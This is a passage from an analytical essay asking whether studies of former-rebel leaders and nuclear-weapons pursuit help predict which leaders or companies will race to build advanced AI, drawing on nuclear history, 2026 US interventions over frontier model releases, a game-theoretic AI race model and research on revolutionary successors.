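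But the conclusion follows only if non-rebels are as cautious about AI as they were about the bomb, and the formula can't show that because the rate among non-rebels cancels out. The share would still be 66 percent if non-rebels had pursued the bomb in 10 percent of their years instead of 1, provided the rebels' rate rose in proportion. A share of zero means that none of the risk comes from rebel pasts, but the risk itself could still be large. If today's leaders were three times as likely to race for AI as non-rebels were to seek the bomb, that would cancel the whole advantage of having no rebels.

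A threefold difference is quite plausible. Many leaders in the nuclear sample governed countries with little prospect of building a bomb, which kept the average low, whereas AI-capable states by definition have the means to develop AI. Schmidt was never a rebel, yet his figure of 28 percent is seven times that for a new leader of a typical country.

### The American and British bombs

The United States and Britain are the only countries in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list that pursued the bomb without a former rebel ever being in charge. Two exceptions among 16 countries do little to weaken a claim about averages. But they may be the most relevant cases for AI, because both countries were rich, technically advanced and politically stable, as most AI-capable states are now, and because the United States built the first bomb.

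Franklin Roosevelt pursued the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to him, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that German scientists were already working on one. Roosevelt approved a large research effort in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. By late 1944 American investigators had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued.

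Winston Churchill had approved Britain's own program a few weeks before Roosevelt's decision. His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had told him it would be unforgivable to let Germany build a bomb first. Clement Attlee had different reasons, because Germany had already lost. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and in January 1947 Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. He later said that Britain could not put itself wholly in American hands.

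Attlee's motive was almost exactly the distrust of allies that Fuhrmann and Horowitz attribute to former rebels, but he had been a social worker, an army officer and a parliamentarian. He came to distrust the United States because it had just broken off cooperation, which would have worried almost any prime minister.

The dataset captures little of this history because it starts in 1945, so Roosevelt appears for that year only. The list omits Harry Truman, who took over in April 1945, three months before the first test, and ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that their result holds when they extend the analysis back to 1940 with fewer controls. That supports the average effect but doesn't explain why non-rebels led the first two programs.

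### Competition after the first bomb

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's main sample excludes countries once they have the bomb. The United States drops out after 1945, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China follow between 1949 and 1964. Most of the nuclear arms race took place among states no longer in the sample.

The findings don't explain decisions like Truman's in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five months earlier, and a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer had advised against building the new weapon. Truman went ahead, largely because the Soviet Union might build one first. No American president from Truman to Reagan had been a rebel, but by the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

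In a footnote, Fuhrmann and Horowitz say that adding nuclear-armed states back in doesn't change their result. But their yes-or-no measure of pursuit doesn't record how many weapons a country builds, how fast, or how carelessly. The United States and China already have advanced AI and are competing over the next systems. Their leaders' position is closer to that of Truman, who already had nuclear weapons in 1950, than to that of Mao, who was still seeking them in 1956. The study contains almost no evidence on what leaders do in Truman's position.

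### Risk-takers who never rebelled

If selection explains the nuclear result, a rebel past is a sign that a leader is willing to take risks, and leaders who were never rebels can be willing too. Churchill had ridden in a cavalry charge in Sudan and escaped from a prison camp in South Africa before he was 26. He took those risks for the British state, so they don't count as rebel experience.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of former rebels and 20 percent of other leaders are unusually willing to gamble. A rebel past would then be a good marker of that willingness. But with former rebels making up 36 percent of leaders, more than a third of the gamblers would never have rebelled. Among 15 leaders with no rebel past, we would expect three gamblers, with about a 96 percent chance of at least one. A single gambler might be enough to draw the others into taking similar risks, if they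 felt they had to keep up.

Not having been a rebel also reveals more about leaders from some countries than from others. Staying out of a civil war is a choice that reveals something about a person, but people who grow up with no rebellion to join never face that choice. Fuhrmann and Horowitz reran their analysis using only countries that had seen a civil war or an irregular change of leader in the previous 25 years, and former rebels were still more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The comparison is most informative about individuals in those countries. In Britain or the Netherlands, bold and timid politicians alike will have no rebel past. Xi's lack of one is largely uninformative too, because he was born after the Communists had won.

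All this matters less if rebellion changes people instead of selecting them. Leaders who never rebelled would then lack one source of overconfidence, though they could become overconfident in other ways, such as by winning an election that most people expected them to lose.

*A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force* (Carter and Smith 2020) treats this willingness as a trait that cannot be observed directly and estimates it from a leader's background, political orientation and psychological traits. Every leader gets a score with a margin of uncertainty, so the method can rank leaders who were never rebels. It would be a better starting point for AI than asking only whether a leader was once a rebel. However, the scores stop in 2004, and among the current leaders who matter most for AI, only Putin and Netanyahu had held national office by then. Willingness to use force may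 also be a poor guide to how a leader would handle a risky technology.

### How rivals judge a leader without a rebel past

A leader's past could matter even if it had no effect on his choices, because other governments know about it. Fuhrmann (2015) argues in the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* that governments treat a rebel past as a sign of aggressive intent. The same plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so a foreign government can't tell from the equipment what a nuclear program is for. It looks at the leader instead, and former rebels resemble the people it expects to want a bomb. In 1961, for example, the CIA described Fidel Castro as constantly needing to rebel and find an adversary.

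Fuhrmann tested this on states that could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium but had not openly tested a weapon. He paired each state with its neighbors and the major powers from 1945 to 2000 and checked which states started militarized disputes against which others. Having a former rebel as leader raised a state's probability of being targeted by 67 percent, after controlling for factors that included the state's own recent aggression. He also tested three signals that should have revealed a government's intentions: a public promise to build the bomb, membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy investment in nuclear power. None had a statistically significant effect.

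The evidence is indirect, since Fuhrmann observed disputes and inferred what governments believed. It is also somewhat fragile. When he looked only at serious plans to attack nuclear facilities, the rebel effect was not significant, because his rules had excluded 21 of the 40 cases. It became significant when he included Israel's plans to bomb Pakistan's plants.

For AI, the most interesting result is that Fuhrmann found no significant effect of a rebel past among pairs of established rivals. He suggests that rivals may already be too suspicious of each other for a leader's biography to matter, which would fit the United States and China. But the rivals-only sample has only 855 observations, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, calculated from his figures, runs from about 0.7 to 1.8. The full-sample estimate of about 1.7 falls within that interval, so the effect could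 be just as large among rivals.

Governments judging a leader with no rebel past may rely on personal impressions. Fuhrmann recalls that George W. Bush met Putin in 2001, looked him in the eye and judged him trustworthy. Putin later invaded Georgia and Ukraine. Military careers may also matter. Horowitz, Potter and colleagues find in *Sizing Up the Adversary* (2018) that governments take threats more seriously from leaders who have seen combat and made a career in the armed forces. Neither Xi nor Trump has seen combat, so each might discount the other's warnings too readily.

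In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare invented cases whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the influence of each feature separately. Ordinary citizens judged a country's resolve largely by its capabilities, what it had at stake, its signals and its past actions. Both they and a group of elite decision makers thought democracies less resolute than autocracies. Signals may have mattered here and not in Fuhrmann's data because resolve is different from aggressive intent.

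Few of these cues would reassure either side in an AI race. The United States and China both have large capabilities and a great deal at stake. An AI model, like a uranium plant, also has civilian and military uses that outsiders can't easily tell apart. Fuhrmann's estimates suggest that when the challenger is a democracy, replacing a democratic target with an undemocratic one has about five and a half times the effect of a leader's rebel past. American officials may therefore be quick to suspect China's intentions even though Xi was never a rebel.

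## Is racing to build AI the kind of risk that was studied?

The findings on military disputes and nuclear weapons apply to AI only if racing to build it is a similar risk, taken by the same sort of person. Racing here means giving up caution to reach more capable AI before a rival does, not just having an AI program. The table compares military disputes, nuclear weapons and AI racing on four points.

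| | Starting a military dispute | Pursuing a nuclear weapon | Racing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the head of government | The head of government, advised by scientists | Mostly companies, though governments can help or restrict them |
| How visible the risk is | Clear: the other side may fight back | Fairly clear: sanctions, isolation, preventive attack | Unclear: experts disagree about the chance of disaster |
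| Who bears the cost | Both sides | Mainly the country seeking the weapon | Possibly everyone |
| One act or many | One act, often with an exact date | A decision to start, then years of work | Thousands of choices in many organizations |

### Who decides

Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that has made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without its leader's backing. Scientists have sometimes acted without political approval, as in 1969, when members of India's Atomic Energy Commission decided to build a small reactor without asking Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. But national leaders have generally made the decision to build a weapon, so it makes sense to look for links between their lives and their countries' nuclear programs.

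OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that built GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, chose when to start training, how much to spend and which safety tests to run. No head of government ordered the development of either model. Frontier AI is more like India's reactor, though on a far larger scale, because technical people started the work and politicians got involved later.

In the United States, President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Companies would take part voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

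Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter did not explain the security concern, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable's users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one narrow case and would probably get similar help from other companies' public models.

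The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. For a while, customers needed government clearance (Fortune, 2026). In early July the administration allowed a general release, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes companies and officials negotiating access case by case.

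The US government can stop a release within hours, and few rules limit when it can do so. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and in October the administration still had not published the framework behind it. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes a similar complaint about the White House's informal intervention over Mythos, which had no specific legal basis. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with the government. This discretion leaves room for a leader's temperament to affect decisions, and to that extent AI policy does resemble a nuclear program.

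It is less clear that Trump made these decisions himself, which matters because the nuclear study is about heads of government, not their departments. The interventions also concerned who could use a finished model, and none of them stopped a company from training the next one.

China's government directs its AI industry more closely. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and since 2023 companies have had to put most public chatbots through a security assessment before release. In 2025 officials pressed companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, accepting some loss of computing power for self-sufficiency. But companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still design and train the models.

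Companies also change the pace of development without government orders. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data.) Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months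 apart.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. Still, nobody in government chose the date. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

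If executives set the pace of AI development, their pasts are the ones that matter, and the data on rebels cover only political leaders. Most new companies fail, so founding one may select for people who like risk, as rebellion seems to. But that is a guess, and a study of heads of government can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

### Hidden dangers, shared costs and small steps

A leader who seeks a nuclear weapon can foresee much of what might go wrong, and the worst outcomes have precedents, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The dangers of advanced AI are much harder to judge. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, says Amodei has estimated the chance of catastrophe at 15 to 25 percent. Other well-informed people have given estimates close to zero or above 50 percent.

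A leader who races because he thinks the danger is imaginary isn't knowingly accepting a risk, so a finding about risk acceptance may not apply to him. Overconfidence describes him better. A former rebel who underestimates the cost of a bomb should be even more likely to underestimate a danger that has no precedent.

The harm also falls on different people. Sanctions on a country that seeks the bomb hurt its own economy, and a preventive strike hits its own territory. An AI system that helps criminals attack hospitals may do most of its damage abroad, while the country that built it keeps the profits, so a fairly cautious leader might accept the risk. This argument is weaker for the worst outcomes. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the racing country's people too, so self-interest alone should make its leader hesitate.

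Finally, historians can usually tell when a leader began pursuing nuclear weapons. Pierre Mendès France and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani both started programs in the year they took office. An AI race builds up from choices about chips, power plants, hiring, safety tests and release dates, few of which look reckless alone, so it may never require a single bold decision. No researcher could code a leader as "racing" in 2026 as confidently as Fuhrmann and Horowitz coded Mao as pursuing the bomb in 1956.

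### Trading safety for speed

If former rebels accept more risk than other people, in AI that would mean giving up safety for speed. Fuhrmann and Horowitz expect their argument to extend to risky policies in general. But leaders who never rebelled make this trade too. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on AI because he worried that it could dull America's technological edge, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. When the administration restricted new models anyway, his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that it was abandoning the strategy for winning a global race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Trump's record is mixed, however, because two of the best American models were withdrawn under his administration.

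Someone who openly worries about AI can also race to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

Dearnaley's comment illustrates this reasoning with rough numbers, in which things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if one of its rivals does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, even for someone appalled by a 20 percent chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If he is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for its rivals' haste and can't treat it as fixed. Amodei says his strategy is to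 set an example that other companies will feel pressure to copy, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition as n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

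Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by skipping precautions.

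The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, because either side's AI would be safe with probability s. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

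se/μ = 1/n, so that s = μ/(en)

If μ is greater than en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If two teams were bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each would choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and half of such races would end in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Their formulas for the overall chance of disaster give the following results.

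| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (μ) | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when the technology rewards ability more than corner-cutting. Extra competitors usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and ability matters a lot. With enmity at e = 0.5 and the importance of ability at μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know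 anyone's capability. This is discouraging for AI, where companies publish their test scores within hours of a release.

The model does not include leaders, and its percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The teams differ in ability but share a single level of enmity, and no government can block a release. They choose their safety levels once, whereas real companies can watch each other and adjust.

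Risk acceptance doesn't appear as a separate variable either, but it affects e because the payoffs are utilities, which already reflect how someone feels about gambling. Suppose that, in material terms, a country's own success is worth 1, a rival's success 0.36 and a disaster 0. A risk-neutral leader, who cares only about the average payoff, values the rival's success at 0.36, so e is 0.64. A more cautious leader, whose utility is the square root of the material payoff, values it at 0.6, so e is 0.4. With two teams, μ = 0.6 and no information, the chance of disaster is 53 percent under two risk-neutral leaders and 25 percent under two cautious ones. But two cautious leaders would also produce the 53 percent if they disliked each other enough to put a rival's success at only 0.13 in material terms. Someone who saw only the racing therefore couldn't tell whether the leaders were risk-neutral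 or were cautious but more hostile to each other.

When every team's capability is known, the strongest team drops its precautions just far enough to make overtaking unattractive to the runner-up. How far that is depends on the runner-up's enmity. A bitter leader of the second-place team could therefore push a milder leader of the first-place team into taking risks, provided the milder one still wanted to win.

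### Fear of a rival

A made-up example shows the difference between fear and a taste for risk. A leader has to choose between restraint, which yields 0.5 for certain, and racing, which yields 1 with probability 0.5, 0.2 with probability 0.4, and 0 with probability 0.1.

The average payoff from racing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.58. This is more than the 0.5 from restraint, so a risk-neutral leader races. A leader with square-root utility gets 0.5 × √1 + 0.4 × √0.2 + 0.1 × √0, or about 0.68, from racing and √0.5, or about 0.71, from restraint, so this leader holds back.

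Now suppose the cautious leader expects the rival to cheat, which cuts the value of restraint to 0.3. The utility of restraint falls to √0.3, or 0.55, while racing still gives 0.68, so he races too, even though his attitude to risk hasn't changed.

| Leader | Utility of restraint | Utility of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, trusts the rival | 0.50 | 0.58 | Races |
| Cautious, trusts the rival | 0.71 | 0.68 | Holds back |
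| Cautious, expects cheating | 0.55 | 0.68 | Races |

A much smaller fear would have been enough to change the cautious leader's mind, because he races once the value of restraint drops below 0.68², or about 0.46. A real leader also wouldn't know in advance whether the rival would cheat. If restraint yields 0.5 when the rival keeps its word and 0.1 when it doesn't, and the odds from racing stay the same, the cautious leader races once he thinks the chance of cheating is above roughly 7 percent. The threshold is that low because the choice was already close. The possibility of cheating also makes restraint a gamble, so caution no longer clearly favors it.

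Fear can therefore lead a cautious leader to race, just as accepting risk can, and it apparently did so when Truman approved the hydrogen bomb. But the two motives respond to different remedies. Inspections that the cautious leader trusted could raise the value of restraint back to 0.5, and he would stop racing. The risk-neutral leader would keep racing, because he preferred it even when he trusted the rival completely. Amodei seems closer to the cautious leader. He delayed one model on his own, but he wants laws to slow the whole American industry and an understanding with China on safety.

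### Sovereign AI

Fuhrmann and Horowitz illustrate the former rebel's attachment to independence with Mao's fear that countries without the bomb would become "nuclear slaves." Park Chung-hee, who led a coup before becoming South Korea's president, wrote of wanting a self-ruling country that didn't lean too heavily on the United States. The closest equivalent today is "sovereign AI," which usually means a country's ability to develop and run AI with its own companies, data and data centers.

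Many leaders with no rebel past want their countries to build AI. Emmanuel Macron has championed the French developer Mistral, and in February 2025 he announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France. Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, in May 2025. That August, the South Korean government under Lee Jae-myung picked five teams to build national models. The United Arab Emirates has paid for its own Falcon models. Narendra Modi, the one leader with a plausible rebel past, also has a national program. His government approved it in 2024 with a budget of a little over $1 billion, which is small compared with Gulf spending.

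In June 2026, the United States cut off every foreign business and ministry that used Fable 5 overnight, and their own governments had no say. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that officials would sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britons away from the best American models. The cutoff gave foreign governments a practical reason to want independence, and Attlee wanted a British bomb for much the same reason. A leader can have this reason without having been a guerrilla.

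Sovereign AI is also much safer to pursue than a nuclear bomb. No treaty forbids it, and investors generally like it. Apart from China, whose access to advanced chips the United States restricts, few countries have suffered diplomatically for pursuing it. It also brings only limited independence, since many of these programs run on American chips. A leader preoccupied with national independence might find that unsatisfying, but other leaders can easily accept it.

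When nearly every AI-capable state has a national AI program, knowing that a leader was once a rebel barely helps predict whether the state has one. Suppose 90 percent of leaders without rebel experience would back a program, and rebel experience multiplies the odds by 8, as in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's full model. The odds would rise from 9 to 1 to 72 to 1, and the probability from 90 percent to just under 99. The effect on the odds would be as large as it was for nuclear weapons, but the difference in leaders' support would be hard to notice.

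### How good is the nuclear comparison?

The comparison has real merit because both technologies have civilian and military uses and seem to offer a large advantage to whoever is ahead. American officials increasingly treat AI this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June order treats the most advanced systems as potential dual-use tools that need early government oversight. Companies have encouraged this view. One security researcher quoted by Kahn said that Anthropic kept describing its product as a munition until the government believed it.

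Private control of AI may also be temporary. Research on nuclear fission began in universities, and Roosevelt's government took over the American work within about three years of fission's discovery. If governments took over frontier AI in the same way, a few people at the top would decide, largely in secret, how fast to go and what to risk. The biographies of presidents and party leaders would then matter much more than they do now.

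The case against the comparison is that pursuing the bomb was rare and often risked isolation or attack, while investing in AI is ordinary economic policy. Cautious politicians support it for the same reasons they support ports and universities. The danger comes from how developers build AI, which depends on details of training and testing that most heads of government never see. A study of which leaders sought the bomb is therefore weak evidence about who will shorten a safety test. Competition between companies may also matter more than anyone's character. Amodei himself warns in his September essay of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

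On balance, the case against the comparison is stronger for most of what now sets the pace of AI, especially decisions about training. The comparison works better for a smaller set of choices made by heads of government, such as whether to attack a rival's data centers or walk out of talks on limits.

The evidence would also apply better if states agreed on binding limits. At present, a leader who wants to race has few international rules to break. Under a treaty that capped the size of training runs, racing would mean running a secret program despite inspections, sanctions and perhaps air strikes, which is close to what many of the leaders in the nuclear study did. Leaders' records would then be useful evidence about who was likely to cheat.

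## Does risk-taking outlast the generation that made the revolution?

Xi Jinping, Kim Jong Un and Mojtaba Khamenei are heirs, meaning leaders of regimes that claim to continue a revolution in which they took no part. If such a regime can pass on its founders' readiness to take risks, the research on revolutionary leaders might still apply to these heirs.

The existing results can't show whether risk-taking outlasts the revolutionary generation, because researchers did not study the successors as a group. Colgan codes only the first generation as revolutionary, so he does not count Khrushchev. When researchers also mark a post-revolutionary period, they usually end it after ten years, which for China means 1959. Later leaders go into the comparison group with the presidents and kings of countries that never had a revolution.

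### Heirs in the comparison group

Suppose that ordinary leaders start a military dispute in 5 percent of their years in office, heirs in 8 percent and founders in 14 percent. Founders then start disputes at 2.8 times the ordinary rate. But if a researcher compares founders with a group made up of one-tenth heirs and nine-tenths ordinary leaders, the group's average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3 percent, and the reported ratio is 14/5.3, or about 2.6. Readers couldn't tell from that ratio that heirs start disputes 60 percent more often than ordinary leaders.

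| Heirs' true rate | Average of the comparison group | Reported ratio for founders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4.7 percent | 3.0 |
| 5 percent | 5.0 percent | 2.8 |
| 8 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.6 |
| 14 percent | 5.9 percent | 2.4 |

Heirs could be much more peaceful than ordinary leaders or just as aggressive as the founders, and the reported ratio would hardly move.

A tenth is probably too high, which makes the problem worse. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) lists regimes that can be used to count heirs. Its opening chapter, *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, defines a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, with mass mobilization and state collapse, that sets off a rapid transformation of the state and society. Levitsky and Way began with 355 autocracies since 1900, kept those that had taken power irregularly and from outside the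 state, and dropped any that had not attempted radical change. They also searched separately for governments that lasted less than a year, which added Finland's in 1918 and Hungary's in 1919, for a total of twenty.

Nine of the twenty regimes appear to have had a clear heir as leader. This count is based on well-known facts about the leaders' lives, because Levitsky and Way do not classify individual leaders as heirs.

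| Regime | First clear heir | Years under clear heirs, 1945–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1915–2000 | Miguel Alemán, 1946 | 48 |
| Soviet Union, 1917–1991 | Leonid Brezhnev, 1964 | 27 |
| Yugoslavia, 1945–1990 | Janez Drnovšek, 1989 | 1 |
| Vietnam, since 1954 | Nong Duc Manh, 2001 | Less than 1 |
| China, since 1949 | Hu Jintao, 2002 | 0 |
| Algeria, since 1962 | Abdelmadjid Tebboune, 2019 | 0 |
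| Cuba, since 1959 | Miguel Díaz-Canel, 2021 | 0 |
| Mozambique, since 1975 | Daniel Chapo, 2025 | 0 |
| Iran, since 1979 | Mojtaba Khamenei, 2026 | 0 |

The table omits borderline cases such as Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who joined China's Communist Party as a student three years before its victory. Mexico's total leaves out 1952 to 1958, when a veteran of the revolution, Adolfo Ruiz Cortines, was president. The other eleven regimes either fell before an heir took over or still have a leader from the revolutionary generation. They are Afghanistan under the first Taliban government, Albania, Angola, Bolivia, Cambodia, Eritrea, Finland, Guinea-Bissau, Hungary, Nicaragua and Rwanda.

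Colgan's main sample stops in 2001 and the nuclear study's in 2000, so clear heirs account for only about 76 of several thousand country-years, and 75 of those come from Mexico and the Soviet Union. North Korea is missing from the list. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a borderline case, and Soviet occupation forces had put its founder in charge. Including it would add some more years, as would using Colgan's looser definition of revolution, but in five of the nine regimes, including China's, the first clear heir took office after the data end.

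### What a successor can inherit

Several of the reasons for expecting founders to take risks disappear when they die. Others do not depend on having been there.

| Reason for taking risks | Can an heir share it? |
|---|---|
| Rebellion attracts people who tolerate danger | No, because heirs rise through a party, an army or a family |
| The leader has personally won by force | No, although heirs grow up with the story |
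| The revolution removed limits on the leader | Yes, unless someone has restored them |
| The population is organized to fight | Yes, if the party and army keep it that way |
| Ideology promises victory in the end | Yes, if the heir believes it |
| Foreign enemies threaten the regime | Yes, and often the same enemies |
| The regime's right to rule rests on the revolution | Yes |

Colgan thinks that founders keep their tolerance for risk in office because personal tendencies are stable and habit reinforces methods that have worked. A successor who inherits the revolutionary state has had a different career. Brezhnev, for example, spent three decades climbing the Soviet hierarchy, after Stalin's purges had emptied many of the posts above him. Someone who rises that way has probably learned to avoid blame, and a party that promotes such people may select for caution.

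Ideology is easier to pass on. Levitsky and Way attribute much of the founders' extraordinary risk-taking to it, since people who are sure they will win in the long run accept dangers that others would not. Schools and party training can teach this overconfidence to people who never fought.

The founding story may have a similar effect. Foreign armies destroyed the revolutionary governments of Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan within a few years, so no heir governed those countries. Heirs govern only where the founders' regime survived, and they may conclude from its survival that boldness works. The loss of the other regimes also makes founders and heirs hard to compare, because the data include founders but no heirs from some of the most reckless regimes. Heirs would therefore look more cautious even if no regime became more cautious over time.

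### The leader or the upheaval

If the trouble after a revolution comes from the upheaval, it should pass within a few years whoever is in charge, but if it comes from the leader, it should last as long as he stays in power. Colgan and Lucas tried to separate the two causes by looking at economic growth, sanctions and alliances. The revolutionary event reduced growth, but only for a short time. The revolutionary leader had a long-term effect on the chance that other countries would impose sanctions. Both the event and the leader changed the country's alliances.

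The sanctions result supports explanations based on the leader, and Colgan and Lucas connect it with people who want to challenge the status quo and have publicly committed to doing so. But other governments impose sanctions, so the result could mean either that revolutionary leaders continue to behave provocatively or that foreign governments are slow to forgive them.

In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, Kim (2016) used Colgan's data for 1955 to 2004 and found that governments under revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to begin killing large numbers of civilians. The risk remained higher when these leaders had been in power for ten to twenty-five years, long after the initial turmoil. Leaders who had seized power by other irregular means did not show a significantly higher risk.

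Kim's result makes it hard to attribute all of the higher risk to the upheaval, but it doesn't show that the founder's character is the cause, because his ideology and the institutions he built are also present while he rules. Kim also found a significantly higher risk only among revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology, one that casts some group as outside the community. An heir could inherit that ideology. Only a change of generation can separate the founder's effect from the regime's, and neither study examines one.

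### Reasons to expect fading

Colgan and Weeks argue that a revolutionary regime can become less aggressive by replacing its first leader with someone more moderate. They expect less moderation where one man controls everything, because nobody else has the power to choose a replacement.

Levitsky and Way reach a compatible view by studying how revolutionary regimes age. They think the unity of the ruling group fades faster than a revolution's other legacies. Founders tend to be more committed to the ideology than their successors and more convinced that enemies surround them. As the founders die, ambition and patronage become the main reasons for loyalty, and the ruling party starts to look like any other political machine. Levitsky and Way also think that regimes become somewhat less willing to shoot at crowds. They cite an unpublished study by Liudmilla Alexeyeva and Valery Chalidze, which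 found that the Soviet government shot at protesters far less after the mid-1960s, when the founding generation had gone.

Risk-taking may also fade because of pressure from abroad. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argues that competition pushes states to behave alike, because those that ignore the usual practices put themselves in danger. His example is the Bolsheviks. Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue some proclamations and then shut the ministry down. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were bargaining with capitalist governments at a conference in Genoa. In *Revolution and World Order* (1993), David Armstrong traces the same process across several revolutions and calls it socialization. A revolutionary state needs trade, recognition and allies, so it gradually accepts the rules that come with them, although it may change some of those rules.

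Lenin was still in charge in 1922, so this kind of learning doesn't have to wait for a new generation. It also doesn't make a state peaceful, because ordinary great powers build up arms, spy on each other and sometimes go to war. If China's leaders have become ordinary in Waltz's sense, they would treat AI much as other great powers do, and the United States is racing too.

### Reasons to expect persistence

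Leaders can feel besieged for as long as their state has enemies. Levitsky and Way observe that unity eroded more slowly in Cuba, Iran, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, where threats from abroad continued for decades. They also say that Cuba's leaders still felt besieged in the early 2000s, but Fidel Castro was still in power then. The example therefore shows how long a founder can keep an outlook, and is little evidence of how his successors would see things.

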